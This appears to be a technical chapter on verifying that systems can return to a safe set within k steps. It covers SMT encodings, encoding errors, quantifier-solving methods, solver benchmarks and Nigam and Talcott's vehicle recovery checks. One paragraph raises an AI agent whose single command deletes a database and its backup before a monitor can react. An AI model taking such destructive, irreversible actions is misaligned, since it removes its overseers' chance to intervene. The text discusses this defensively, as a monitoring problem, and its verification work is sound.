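The check becomes simpler if the user names the controller that will bring the system back. Let c(s) be the state that the controller moves to from s. The way back is then no longer a choice, and the negated check becomes

Out ∧ t₁ = c(sₙ) ∧ t₂ = c(t₁) ∧ … ∧ tₖ = c(tₖ₋₁) ∧ ¬Home

All the variables are now existentially quantified, so a quantifier-free search for a counterexample is enough. If the search finds none, the controller returns the system to the safe set within k steps from every tested state.

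This conclusion holds only if the controller follows the transition rule. A controller defined as "set d to 0" would pass at once. A second query catches this mistake by searching for a state s where T(s, c(s)) is false.

A failed check rules out only the controller being checked. Suppose a controller for the reserve example saves fuel by repairing only while r is at least 10. It waits forever from (1, 9), so the check reports (1, 9), even though a single repair would lead back to S. A controller that repairs whenever it can would fail only at the six states with d greater than r, where every other controller also fails.

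In one scenario from Nigam and Talcott's experiments, a car follows another that may brake at up to 5 m/s². The trusted controller failed to restore the required distance in 2, 3 or 4 ticks of 0.1 seconds each. When they substituted a very aggressive controller, the check passed with 2 ticks, so the earlier failures did not show that recovery was impossible.

If the environment can also act during the recovery, the user adds a variable for each disturbance, such as the other car's braking. In the negated check, these variables also fall under "there exists", because the solver searches for disturbances that make the controller fail. The query stays quantifier-free, and a pass proves that the controller succeeds against every disturbance in the model, which is a stronger result than recoverability.

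Tools that check properties of several paths involve a similar trade-off. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) describes MCHyper, an early model checker for such properties, as requiring explicit witnesses wherever a property contains "there exists".

### Encoding errors

A mistake in the formula can cause a false alarm or make the check pass when it should fail. False alarms are easier to diagnose because the solver returns a state to inspect, whereas it returns only "unsat" when the check passes.

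A common mistake is to use the wrong connective after a quantifier. Conditions on a path need "and" after "there exists" and "implies" after "for all". If the inner part of the negated check were ∀t₁, …, tₖ: (Back ∧ ¬Home), it would require every combination of values to form a valid path. That is false for any realistic system, so the solver would return "unsat" and every such system would pass.

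Deadlocked states, which have no successor, can cause both false alarms and missed traps. Suppose a robot switches off at its dock and the model gives it no further move. From one step away, the robot can reach the dock but cannot complete a path of k = 3 steps through it. Back is then false for that route, and the check reports a false alarm. Now suppose the robot can roll down a ramp in one step and get stuck at the bottom, again with no further move. No path of ten steps includes the bottom of the ramp, so a check at n = 10 misses the trap.

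Adding a transition from each deadlocked state back to itself fixes both errors. Hsu and colleagues do this and mark such states as halted. The added transitions don't change which states the system can reach within n steps, or which states can return to the safe set within k steps.

In the worst case, the transition rule allows no steps. For example, a modeller may write r′ = r − 1 for repairs, then add r′ = r as a condition on all actions and another line that rules out drifts and waits. Out is then false for every n above 0, and the claim "for all ways out" is vacuously true because there are none. Two tests reveal this. Out on its own should be satisfiable, and the check should fail when the user replaces S with the empty set, because no state can return to an empty set.

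If the modeller shortens Home to S(tₖ), the check tests only the last state. This is correct when the model has a wait move, since a system that returns to S early can wait there until step k. Without a wait move, the check requires the system to be in S after exactly k steps, rather than within k steps. If we delete the wait move from the reserve example, every step changes d by 1, so three steps from d = 0 always end at an odd distance. The check with k = 3 then reports the initial state (0, 20), even though it is already safe. A reported state in S is a clear sign of this error or of a deadlock. The full "or" in Home avoids this error as long as every state has a successor.

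Bit-vector arithmetic wraps around, which causes errors. With integers, a modeller can write the repair rule as r′ = r − 1 and r′ ≥ 0, which blocks repairs when the reserve is empty. With 5-bit unsigned numbers, 0 − 1 is 31, which satisfies r′ ≥ 0. A repair then leads from (1, 0) to (0, 31), and the check misses the loss of the reserve. The user can find this error by asking the solver for a single step that increases r, which should be impossible.

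Signed comparison can cause the opposite error. The 5-bit pattern for 20 means −12 when read as a signed number, so the condition r > 0 is false when the reserve is full. Repairs are then impossible at the start, and the check reports (1, 20) after a single drift.

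## Solving a formula with "for all" and "there exists"

The negated check looks for a state from which every path of at most k steps stays outside the safe set S. There can be billions of paths, so solvers avoid trying them one by one. One method, quantifier elimination, uses algebra to find the exact condition under which a way back to S exists. Another method finds one way back, discards every state from which it works, and repeats until no states remain or it finds a state with no way back.

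### Quantifier elimination

Suppose a satellite's distance d from its assigned position and its fuel r are real numbers. In one step, it can burn any amount u of its fuel to move u closer, and it is safe when d ≤ 0. It can return in one step if

∃u: 0 ≤ u ∧ d ≤ u ∧ u ≤ r

The variable u has two lower bounds, 0 and d, and one upper bound, r. A suitable u exists exactly when each lower bound is at most the upper bound, so the formula is equivalent to

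0 ≤ r ∧ d ≤ r

This condition no longer contains u. Since fuel is never negative, the satellite can return exactly when d ≤ r. The negated check then becomes an ordinary search for a tested state with d > r.

This procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, works for linear inequalities over the real numbers. Over the integers, the result can also require divisibility conditions. For example, if every burn moved the satellite by exactly 2 units, a return would require ∃u: d = 2u. Over the reals this is always true, with u = d/2, but over the integers it is true only when d is even, so the result must include the condition "2 divides d".

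For a path of several steps, we can eliminate one step at a time, starting from the end. In the reserve example, the states with a step into S satisfy

∃d′, r′: T(d, r, d′, r′) ∧ d′ = 0

Each action defines d′ and r′ by equations, so we only have to substitute. A drift would need d = −1, which is outside the range. A repair needs d = 1 and r ≥ 1, and a wait needs d = 0. The return set R₁ is therefore d = 0 ∨ (d = 1 ∧ r ≥ 1). Repeating the calculation with R₁ as the target gives R₂, and repeating it with R₂ gives R₃.

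The formulas can grow quickly. With 10 lower and 10 upper bounds on a variable, Fourier–Motzkin elimination produces 100 inequalities. If these split evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next variable, removing it produces 2,500, and removing a third variable with the same even split produces 1,562,500. Many of these inequalities are redundant, but the solver has to identify them. A user who only wants to know whether the check passes doesn't need the full condition.

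### The counterexample-guided loop

The counterexample-guided loop uses two solvers, and neither has to handle quantifiers. The state solver searches for a state that might be unable to return to the safe set within k steps, and the path solver searches for a path that returns from that state in time.

1. The state solver finds a tested state outside S that no earlier round has excluded. If there is none, the check passes.
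2. The path solver looks for a way back of at most k steps from this state. If there is none, the state is a counterexample and the check fails.
3. If there is a way back, the program works out which other states the same actions rescue, excludes them all, and returns to step 1.

*Solving Exists/Forall Problems With Yices* (Dutertre, 2015) describes a general algorithm for finding an x that satisfies ∀y Φ(x, y), where Φ has no quantifiers. The negated check has this form if x is the state and y is the path back to the safe set. *Abstraction-Based Algorithm for 2QBF* (Janota and Marques-Silva) uses a similar iterative algorithm for formulas with only Boolean variables.

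In the reserve example with k = 3, suppose we test all 84 states with d from 0 to 3 and r from 0 to 20. The 21 states with d = 0 are already safe, which leaves 63. One possible run is:

| Round | State found | Way back | States excluded | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 20) | One repair | d = 1 and r ≥ 1 (20 states) | 43 |
| 2 | (2, 20) | Two repairs | d = 2 and r ≥ 2 (19 states) | 24 |
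| 3 | (3, 20) | Three repairs | d = 3 and r ≥ 3 (18 states) | 6 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | None | None | 6 |

To find the states to exclude in round 2, the program replays two repairs from an unknown state (d, r). The first repair requires d > 0 and r > 0, and leads to (d − 1, r − 1). The second requires d − 1 > 0 and r − 1 > 0, and leads to (d − 2, r − 2). This state is safe if d − 2 = 0, so two repairs lead from any state with d = 2 and r ≥ 2 to a safe state.

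In round 4, the path solver finds no way back from (1, 0), because a repair needs reserve and the other actions do not reduce d. The loop stops and returns (1, 0) as a counterexample. If the state solver had picked (1, 0) in round 1, as it could have, the loop would have stopped then.

The choice of path also affects the number of rounds. From (1, 20), the path solver might find a drift followed by two repairs. That sequence uses two units of reserve, so it doesn't work from (1, 1), and the loop needs another round to exclude that state.

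If the list of actions is finite, the loop always ends. Each sequence of actions can appear only once, because the program then excludes every state that the sequence returns to the safe set. The reserve example has 27 sequences, so the loop takes at most 28 rounds, however large the reserve is. If the program excluded only the state it had just tested, it could need 57 rounds to exclude the recoverable states in this example, and about 3 million if the reserve could hold a million units.

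If the designers test only states with r ≥ 3, the same three sequences exclude 18 states each. Together they cover all 54 tested states outside S, so the state solver finds no remaining state in round 4 and the check passes.

The encoding affects how much each round excludes. Libre-Chip hosts a copy of a short example script for the solver Z3, in which step 3 inserts the path solver's values into the formula. If these values are states, as in the SMT-LIB fragment for the reserve example, the way back from (1, 20) begins with the state (0, 19). No other state outside S has a step to (0, 19), so the round excludes only (1, 20). If the formula instead had a variable for the action chosen at each step and calculated the states from those actions, the same script would exclude all 20 states that one repair brings back to S.

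### Generalising when actions contain numbers

The satellite that can burn any amount of fuel has infinitely many actions. Suppose the state solver finds d = 4 and r = 10, and the path solver finds the burn u = 7. This burn rescues only the states with d ≤ 7 ≤ r. The state solver might then find d = 8 and r = 9, the path solver might find u = 8.5, and the loop could continue forever.

Model-based projection avoids this by replacing the number with an expression. It is related to quantifier elimination but takes less computation. At d = 4 and r = 10, the larger of the two lower bounds on u is d, so the program sets u = d. This choice works for every state with 0 ≤ d ≤ r, so the program excludes all of those states in one round. With m lower bounds and m upper bounds, the projection produces 2m − 1 conditions, whereas full elimination produces m². The loop still ends because each round uses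 one of the m lower bounds and no bound has to be used twice.

Bjørner and Janota (2015), in *Playing with Quantified Satisfaction*, describe solving as a game between a "for all" player and a "there exists" player. In their small example, the "for all" player chooses true or false for u₁ and u₂, and the "there exists" player replies with values for e₁ and e₂. When u₁ and u₂ are both true, the reply "e₁ true, e₂ false" wins. The same reply wins whenever u₂ is true, so the "for all" player must make u₂ false. The reply "e₁ false, e₂ true" wins in both of those cases, so two replies are enough for all four opening moves. For arithmetic, Bjørner and Janota combine this search for the reason a move failed with model-based projection.

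A single solver can also run this process internally. The method in *Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic by Counterexample-Guided Instantiation* (Reynolds, King and Kuncak, 2017) replaces the variables under "for all" with expressions, for example by setting u = d, and adds the resulting quantifier-free formulas until it reaches an answer. It is a decision procedure, meaning it always finishes with a correct answer, for linear real and linear integer arithmetic formulas with one switch between "there exists" and "for all". The negated check has one such switch.

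Other solvers combine these ideas differently. Niemetz, Preiner and colleagues (2018) report that Z3 generalises a counterexample by looking for expressions in the formula that have the same value. *QSMA* (2023), the algorithm behind the solver YicesQS, replaces each quantified part of a formula with a true-or-false placeholder, guesses its value, and then tries to confirm the guess. In the negated check, the quantified part is "a way back exists", so the algorithm must confirm that this is false.

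The loop can also produce the complete condition for recovery. *Anatomy of Alternating Quantifier Satisfiability*, by Phan, Bjørner and Monniaux, eliminates quantifiers by repeating such a test and joining the conditions it finds with "or" until no more remain. In the reserve example, joining d = 0 with the three exclusions in the table gives R₃.

### Which theories allow an exact answer

If a system has finitely many states, we can encode the check as a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), which has only true-or-false variables. An algorithm can always decide such a formula, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete, whereas SAT is NP-complete (QBF Workshop, 2015). If the quantifiers switch only once, the problem is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as Janota and Marques-Silva explain. We can confirm a proposed solution to an ordinary SAT problem by inserting its values, but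 in the negated check we have to solve another SAT problem to confirm that a proposed state has no way back.

Linear arithmetic is also decidable over both the integers and the reals, even when the variables are unbounded. The integers are harder, and if quantifiers can alternate without restriction, the worst-case time for them grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The negated check has only one alternation, but its worst case over the integers is still exponential.

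Polynomial arithmetic over the reals lets the modeller multiply variables. For example, suppose a car with speed v must stop within a distance x ≥ 0, and can brake at any rate b up to 5 m/s². It can stop in time if

∃b: 0 ≤ b ≤ 5 ∧ v² ≤ 2bx

Hard braking is best, so we can set b = 5 and obtain v² ≤ 10x. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every quantified formula in this theory. But the standard elimination method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables, and every step of the unrolling adds variables. Over the integers, no algorithm can decide all such formulas.

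Functions such as sine rule out a general exact method even over the reals. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer, so a formula with sine can express any polynomial equation over the integers. A model of a satellite's orbit or a robot arm often needs sine, and its user then has to accept answers that are correct only to within a tolerance.

### Answers up to a tolerance

*Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) describes a solver that lets the user choose a tolerance δ greater than 0. The solver answers either that the formula is unsatisfiable or that its δ-weakening is satisfiable. The δ-weakening relaxes each condition by δ, so that d ≤ r becomes d ≤ r + δ. Both answers can be correct for the same formula, in which case the solver may give either.

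*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), by the same three researchers, extends this approach to formulas with both "for all" and "there exists". Every quantified variable must have a bounded range. For such a formula, an algorithm can determine either that it is true or that a slightly stricter version is false.

How this affects a claim of recovery depends on which question the user asks the solver. Suppose the satellite can return exactly when d ≤ r, and that δ is 0.01.

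- The negated check searches for a state with d > r. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", every tested state can return, and the tolerance does not weaken this result. Otherwise, the solver has shown only that some state satisfies d > r − 0.01. That state could be d = 5 and r = 5.005, which can return with 0.005 units of fuel left, so the report may be a false alarm.
- A direct search for a way back has the opposite weakness. The solver may report a way back from d = 5 and r = 4.995, because the weakened condition allows for the missing 0.005 units of fuel. The satellite in fact runs out of fuel before it arrives.

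A smaller δ removes many false alarms but not all. If the satellite can reach a state where d = r, it can return from that state with no fuel to spare. The weakened condition d > r − δ is true there for every positive δ, so the solver may still report a false alarm.

Errors can also add up along a path. If the solver allows an error of 0.01 in the distance at each step, after 20 steps the satellite's computed position could be 0.2 units away from where its actions would take it, or further if the system amplifies errors. The user can check a reported path back by keeping only its actions and recalculating the states from the start, with strict bounds on rounding errors.

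*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) solves formulas of the same form as the negated check. Its method, branch-and-prune, starts with a box containing all candidate values, splits it into smaller boxes, and discards parts that cannot contain a solution. For the negated check, a solver that finds a way back to the safe set from one state could discard the surrounding states from which the same way back works. Numerical errors need careful control because they could produce a way back that works from no state, and the loop could then stop making progress.

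Kong and colleagues tested the method on global optimisation and on finding Lyapunov functions, which decrease as a system approaches its resting point. These problems are related, but the tests do not measure how well the method handles long return paths.

### How current solvers perform

SMT-COMP (2025), the annual competition for SMT solvers, gives a rough idea of which quantified formulas solvers can handle. Each solver had 20 minutes and about 30 gigabytes of memory per formula. The table lists the solver that solved the most formulas in each of six groups, using the competition's names for the groups.

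| Group | Theory | Formulas | Best solver | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPArith | Floating-point arithmetic | 1,849 | Bitwuzla | 1,751 (95%) |
| BV | Bit-vectors | 1,040 | cvc5 | 952 (92%) |
| LIA | Linear integer arithmetic | 300 | Z3-alpha | 234 (78%) |
| Equality_NonLinearArith | Non-linear arithmetic with unspecified functions | 10,232 | cvc5 | 6,722 (66%) |
| ABV | Arrays and bit-vectors | 2,487 | cvc5 | 1,315 (53%) |
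| ALIA | Arrays and linear integer arithmetic | 1,537 | cvc5 | 329 (21%) |

The formulas come from many applications and differ between groups, so the percentages don't predict the success rate for recoverability checks. They are still a reason to try an encoding without arrays where possible. For instance, a model can represent four fuel tanks with four separate variables instead of an array.

The reserve example uses linear integer arithmetic. In the SMT-COMP results for that theory, Z3-alpha solved 234 formulas, cvc5 solved 223 and YicesQS solved 181. Z3-alpha builds on Z3, which SMT-COMP's rules required its developers to enter as well, and Z3 also solved 234. More time made little difference, since within 24 seconds Z3-alpha had solved 230 of its 234 formulas and cvc5 had solved all of its 223. A user whose solver is still running after a few minutes may gain more from changing the formula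 than from waiting.

For linear real and polynomial arithmetic, SMT-COMP's *Arith (Single Query Track)* (2024) gives results for a mixed group of 1,666 formulas, 1,013 of which use linear real arithmetic. The solver cvc5 solved 1,472 of the 1,666, and YicesQS solved 1,408.

### What to do with "unknown"

When a solver returns "unknown", the user should first find out why. The SMT-LIB command `(get-info :reason-unknown)` prints a reason, such as a lack of memory or an incomplete method.

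Incomplete methods are common for formulas with arrays or unspecified functions. *Quantified Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, 2025) describes E-matching, an incomplete method that Z3 uses. It looks for expressions in the formula that match a pattern and substitutes their parts for the variables in the "for all" statement. In the paper's example, f(g(x, c)) = a must hold for every x, and the formula also contains b = c, g(c, b) = c and f(b) ≠ a. Since b and c are equal, g(c, b) matches the pattern g(x, c) with x = b. This gives f(g(b, c)) = a, which simplifies to f(b) = a and contradicts f(b) ≠ a. E-matching can find contradictions this way, but running out of matches does not prove that the formula is satisfiable.

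Another solver may succeed because it chooses different expressions to insert. Marek Dančo compared two strategies for choosing them at the SMT Workshop (2025). Model-based instantiation always finds values that refute the current candidate, but those values may rule out few other candidates. Enumerative instantiation tries the available expressions systematically, but many of them may not refute the current candidate. His early experiments combined the two strategies.

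If other solvers also fail, the user can make the problem easier:

- Try a smaller return bound, since a pass with k = 5 also settles k = 20.
- Divide the tested states into groups, such as one for each value of d, and check each group separately. The whole check passes if every group passes.
- Name a recovery controller, which removes the inner quantifier.
- Run the counterexample-guided loop as a separate program and save every exclusion.

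Saved exclusions remain valid even if the loop doesn't finish. If the run on the reserve example had stopped after round 2, it would still have proved that the system can return from every state with d = 1 or d = 2 and at least d units of reserve. The user could then focus on the other 24 states outside S.

### Checking a result independently

Solvers are large programs and can contain errors, although SMT-COMP recorded no wrong answers from any entrant for linear integer arithmetic in 2025. An independent check lets the user confirm a result without relying on the solver that produced it.

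When a check fails, we can test the reported state and the path to it the same way we test values printed after "unknown". It is best to have a different solver search for a way back, or to ask for a proof that there is none. In a small finite system, a program can also search all paths of at most k steps from the state.

When a check passes, there is no counterexample to inspect, but the exclusions from the loop can serve as a proof. In the reserve example with r ≥ 3, the proof is a list of three sequences and the condition for each:

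- One repair if d = 1.
- Two repairs if d = 2.
- Three repairs if d = 3.

A checker must confirm that each sequence leads back to S from every state that satisfies its condition, and that the conditions cover every tested state outside S. Both checks are quantifier-free. If the solver doesn't provide a list of these sequences and their conditions, the user can get one by running the loop separately.

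QBF solvers can provide the same kind of evidence. Bjørner, Janota and Klieber explain in *On Conflicts and Strategies in QBF* that a formula is true exactly when the "there exists" player has a winning strategy. In their example, ∀u ∃e: (u ∨ e) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬e), the winning strategy is e = ¬u. Substituting ¬u for e gives (u ∨ ¬u) ∧ (¬u ∨ u), which is true for both values of u. In a recoverability check, a winning strategy gives a way back to the safe set from each tested state.

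*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) reports that dReal, a solver that works to within a numerical tolerance, can handle models with sine or other non-linear functions and produces proofs that an interactive theorem prover can check. The version the paper describes handles formulas that use only "there exists", so it suits a check in which the user has already specified the recovery controller.

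## Published checks and their solving times

Nigam and Talcott, unlike SMT-COMP, timed recovery checks directly. They used models of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and of one car following another.

### A vehicle with two controllers

Every 0.1 seconds (one tick), a decision module measures the risk. While the risk is at its lowest level, the module uses the unverified primary controller, which may rely on machine learning. It switches to the simpler safe controller when the risk rises.

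The names of the four risk levels ("safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad") can be confusing, because the safe set S is the level "safer", and the level "safe" triggers the switch.

At the crossing, the level depends on the car's speed v and its distance from the crossing. Let dStop be the distance the car needs to stop under full braking. In one version, the car is "safer" at a distance of at least dStop + 3v, "safe" from dStop + 2v, "unsafe" from dStop + v, and "bad" below that. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are margins in seconds. For a car that travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², dStop is 6.25 m, which gives these levels:

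| Level | Distance to the crossing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| Safer | 36.25 m or more |
| Safe | 26.25 m to 36.25 m |
| Unsafe | 16.25 m to 26.25 m |
| Bad | Less than 16.25 m |

Maude, a tool that runs models written as rewrite rules, executes the vehicle model with symbols in place of numbers. For an acceleration a, each tick adds the constraints v′ = v + 0.1a for the speed and y′ = y + 0.1(v + v′)/2 for the position. One symbolic run covers infinitely many concrete runs. Maude lists the symbolic runs, and the solver Z3 searches for values that satisfy a run's constraints and violate the property. These constraints are non-linear because dStop contains v². If the search finds no violation, the property holds for every speed, position and acceleration within the stated limits.

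### From one recovery to a run of any length

Nigam and Talcott call a vehicle recoverable for a number of ticks t if every run that starts at "safe" or "safer" meets two conditions:

- The vehicle is never "bad", even between two samples.
- Whenever the vehicle is "safe" at tick i, it is "safer" at tick i + t.

Here t corresponds to the return bound k, but the property covers every run under the given controllers, whereas k-step recoverability needs only one path back. The formula also requires the vehicle to be "safer" at exactly tick i + t, although the paper's explanation describes a return within t ticks. If a vehicle is "safer" after two ticks and "safe" again after three, it passes at t = 2 and fails at t = 3. Passing at one bound therefore does not guarantee passing at a larger one, though it would for k-step recoverability.

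Runs can be infinitely long, so a solver cannot unroll them all. The one-period version of the property covers only runs of t ticks that start at "safe", and requires each to end at "safer" without being "bad" at any moment. Nigam and Talcott prove that the two versions are equivalent if the vehicle never drops from "safer" to below "safe" in one tick and the sampling interval is adequate. The weakest form of adequacy requires that a vehicle that is "safe" or "safer" at two successive samples cannot have been "bad" between them.

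The proof divides a run into normal periods and recovery periods. During a normal period, every sample is "safer", and adequacy rules out "bad" moments between samples. When a normal period ends, the vehicle must be at "safe", because it cannot skip that level. The one-period check covers runs that start at "safe", so the vehicle returns to "safer" without becoming "bad", and a new normal period begins. By induction, this holds for any number of periods. The converse holds because the first t ticks of any run from "safe" form a one-period run.

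The induction also holds only if every recovery starts from a state that the check covered. Nigam and Talcott assume this when they treat the state after each tick as another instance of the same scenario. But in one of their illustrations, a car at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² and reaches 10.2 m/s after one tick, which is above the 10 m/s maximum in their example limits. A later recovery could then start at a speed that the check didn't cover. To rule this out, the user has to show that the limits form an inductive invariant.

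Adequacy also lets the solver check that no sample is "unsafe" or "bad" instead of checking every moment of a recovery. This shortcut is stricter than the definition, which lets the vehicle pass through "unsafe" on its way back, so it may raise a false alarm.

The proof needs no model of the primary controller, only limits on what the vehicle can do in one tick, so the method suits learned controllers in vehicles, where physics sets those limits. An AI agent that runs commands on a computer may have no comparable limit. If one command can delete a database and its backup, the system can go from the lowest risk to the highest between two samples. The decision module would then have to examine each command before it takes effect.

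The solving times also depend on the vehicle's simple physics, which Nigam and Talcott wrote as a few equations. With a learned world model, the transition rule could contain a neural network, and these times would not apply.

### Results for the two scenarios

Nigam and Talcott ran the checks on a six-core computer with 16 GB of memory and stopped any experiment that reached an hour. The table lists the main results. Its crossing scenarios use an amended definition of "safer".

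| Scenario | t | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, perfect sensor | 4 | Fail | 27 s |
| Crossing, perfect sensor | 5 | Pass | 621 s |
| Crossing, sensor error up to 33% or 50% | 5 | Fail | 103 s and 104 s |
| Crossing, sensor error up to 10% or 12.5% | 5 | Pass | 637 s and 734 s |
| Following, leader brakes at up to 5 m/s² | 2 | Fail | 5 s |
| Following, leader brakes at up to 5 m/s² | 3 | Fail | 81 s |
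| Following, leader brakes at up to 5 m/s² | 4 | Fail | 1,126 s |
| The same, with a harder-braking controller | 2 | Pass | 38 s |
| Following, leader brakes at up to 2 m/s² | 2 | Pass | 43 s |

The crossing scenario fails at t = 4 and passes at t = 5 because of how long the car must brake to become "safer". Under full braking, the distance to the crossing and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. For a car that has only just stayed "safe" at speed v₀, this difference is 2v₀. The car becomes "safer" when three times its current speed is at most 2v₀, so it must lose a third of its initial speed. From 10 m/s, at 8 m/s², this takes 0.42 seconds, or between four and five ticks.

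If the experiments used these limits, the check failed at t = 4 because no controller could have returned the car to "safer" in time. When Nigam and Talcott raised the margin for "safer" from 3 seconds to 5, the check failed at t = 5 as well, which fits the same calculation. With the larger margin, the car would have to lose three-fifths of its speed, which takes 0.75 seconds, or eight ticks.

The sensor error is a percentage of the distance between the car and the pedestrian. With an error of up to 12.5%, a car 20 m away may misplace the pedestrian by up to 2.5 m. The largest error that the controller tolerates at t = 5 is between 12.5% and 33%. Nigam and Talcott did not run these cases at t = 4 because recovery failed there even with a perfect sensor.

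#### The counterexample at very low speed

With the original definition of "safer", the check at the crossing failed at t = 4 and t = 5. In the counterexample, the car was moving very slowly about 0.5 m from the crossing. All the level boundaries depend on speed, so they get closer together as the car slows. At 0.1 m/s, "safer" starts at about 0.3 m and "bad" at about 0.1 m.

Nigam and Talcott responded by also counting the car as "safer" if its speed is below a fixed limit or if it is far enough from the crossing. With this larger safe set, the check passes at t = 5.

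The slow car could probably have recovered under the original definition too. At 0.5 m, a car is "safe" at speeds between about 0.17 and 0.25 m/s. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s², it stops within one tick, and a stationary car counts as "safer". The failure therefore seems to come from the controller, or from how the model handles a car that is about to stop. Changing the controller might have fixed the failure without enlarging the safe set.

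The new definition also creates a problem for the theorem. Suppose the speed limit for "safer" is 1 m/s and a car is moving at 0.9 m/s, 0.5 m from the crossing. The car is "safer", so the primary controller is in control and may accelerate at 2 m/s². One tick later the car is moving at 1.1 m/s, 0.4 m from the crossing, and is "bad", because at that speed "bad" covers every distance below about 1.2 m. The car skipped "safe", so the safe controller had no chance to act.

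Nigam and Talcott report that their tool ruled out such skips in every scenario, taking about a second for each. By the published definitions, this is possible only if the check left out slow cars near the crossing. Their paper gives the minimum speed as 2 m/s in one passage and 0 in another. If the check started only from cars moving at 2 m/s or more, braking could still bring a car below that speed, and the induction would not cover what happens next. The pass at t = 5 is evidence for a single recovery, but extending it to runs of any length requires another check that includes these slow cars.

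#### Following another car

The risk levels in the table's car-following results come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a rule for the distance a car should keep from the one in front. The rule allows for the follower's reaction time and for hard braking by the leader. The original rule has only two levels, so a car that leaves "safer" is immediately "bad" and has no room to recover. Nigam and Talcott added the levels in between by calculating the distance for reaction times of one, two and three ticks. A car at "safer" can then misjudge the risk for two ticks before it breaks the rule.

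When the leader brakes at no more than 2 m/s², the tool proved in 304 seconds that the sampling interval is adequate. It also proved that the car recovers in two ticks. The theorem extends the result to longer runs, provided the car stays within the limits of the check. When the leader can brake at 5 m/s², the adequacy checks did not finish within an hour, so the harder-braking controller's pass at t = 2 covers only one recovery period.

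Nigam and Talcott also tried levels based on time gaps, similar to those at the crossing. All three versions failed at t = 5, with each check taking 11 or 12 seconds, and Nigam and Talcott suggest that a more sophisticated controller is probably necessary. But at 140 km/h, the top of their example speed range, even full braking seems too slow. With margins of 3, 2 and 1 seconds, a car that is only just "safe" is about 39 m short of "safer". In half a second, braking at 8 m/s² reduces the speed by 4 m/s and the required distance by about 30 m, even if that distance includes the stopping distance. If the leader is travelling at the same speed and does not accelerate, no controller can make up the remaining distance in that time, so a larger t would help more than a better controller.

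The results for margins of 6, 4 and 2 seconds are inconsistent under the published definitions. One check found that a car at "safe" in two successive samples could not be "bad" between them. A check of a stricter form of adequacy failed for the same pair of samples, and Nigam and Talcott attribute the failure to a car that passes through "bad". The car failed to recover in this version anyway, but the conflict is a reason to confirm a passing result independently before relying on it.

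#### How the time grows with t

In the RSS scenario with the cautious controller, each extra tick multiplied the solving time by about 14 to 16. At that rate, t = 5 would take more than four hours. At the crossing, the two scenarios that failed at both t = 4 and t = 5 took only about 3.4 times as long at t = 5 as at t = 4. Each tick adds variables and lets the symbolic runs branch again, so the rate of growth depends on the model and the controller.

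At the crossing, checks that passed also took longer than checks that failed. At t = 5, passing checks took 621 to 734 seconds, while failing checks took 93 to 115 seconds. A search can stop at the first counterexample, but it has to rule out every symbolic run to prove recovery.

### Solving times with both quantifiers

All of these checks fix the controller, so their solving times do not include searching through all possible ways back to the safe set. Nigam and Talcott did encounter alternating quantifiers in the strongest form of adequacy, which requires that the risk level change at most once between samples. They considered this form too difficult to prove automatically and used weaker ones.

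The resilience scores of Chen and colleagues do not measure this cost either, since each score evaluates a single run.

HyperQB and other bounded checkers for properties that relate several paths are closer to the k-step return check. *OmegaHyper* compares HyperQB and several other tools on 120 benchmarks, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run.

One group of these benchmarks concerns robot planning on grids of increasing size. Its property has the form "there exists a path such that for every path", with the same single switch of quantifiers as the negated recoverability check. The table gives times in seconds for three of the tools. HyperLasso and the version of HyperSMV used here unroll the system to a fixed depth, while OmegaHyper lists the system's states explicitly.

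| Grid | HyperSMV | HyperLasso | OmegaHyper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 20 × 20 | 1.8 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 40 × 40 | 3.7 | 42 | 0.9 |
| 60 × 60 | 16 | 201 | 1.1 |

HyperQB, with its SMT encoding, took 4.6 seconds for the 40 × 40 grid and 366 seconds for the 60 × 60 grid. Both grids had on the order of 10⁷ reachable states, so a larger state space is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

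A related group of robot benchmarks shows the effect of depth more clearly. They were run with HyperLasso, which works much like the counterexample-guided loop, in that an SMT solver proposes a counterexample and a second program tests it. HyperLasso's unrolling bound grows sixfold from the smallest grid to the largest. The tool solved the two smallest grids in 4.1 and 42 seconds and ran out of time on the other two. However, the grid grows along with the bound, so these times do not isolate the effect of depth or give a growth rate that a user could apply to k.

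A model with many states can still be easy to check if the counterexample is short. HyperLasso found a violation in 1.2 seconds in a benchmark that has about 10³⁰ states and that OmegaHyper could not solve. A recoverability check with small n and k could be fast for the same reason, even on a very large model.

Proving that no counterexample exists was much harder for the bounded tools. OmegaHyper solved 37 benchmarks that none of them could, and 34 of those needed such a proof. A bounded tool would have had to unroll the system to its completeness threshold, the depth beyond which no new kind of violation can appear, and that was far deeper than these tools could go. A recoverability check with fixed n and k avoids such deep unrolling only because a pass doesn't cover states beyond depth n.

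Alternation also puts bounded tools at a disadvantage because industrial tools support quantified Boolean formulas less well than SAT problems, as *AutoHyper* (2023) points out. In the experiments, AutoHyper, OmegaHyper's predecessor, which lists states explicitly, was about as fast as bounded checking and often orders of magnitude faster. For a finite model with up to a few million states, it therefore makes sense to try an explicit search, forward from the start and backward from S, before an SMT encoding.

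The six benchmarks on self-stabilisation are the closest in subject to recoverability. Self-stabilisation is the ability of a distributed system to return to correct behaviour from any state. In the largest of these benchmarks, which have about a million states each, OmegaHyper proved one property in 5.8 seconds and refuted another in 0.5 seconds. HyperLasso refuted the second property in 0.2 seconds, but none of the bounded tools could prove the first.

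## Irreversible drift that appears only after many steps

With k = 3, the check of the reserve example first fails at depth 39, in state (3, 2), so a user who stopped at depth 38 would have seen no sign of the failure.

### Why the failure takes 39 steps

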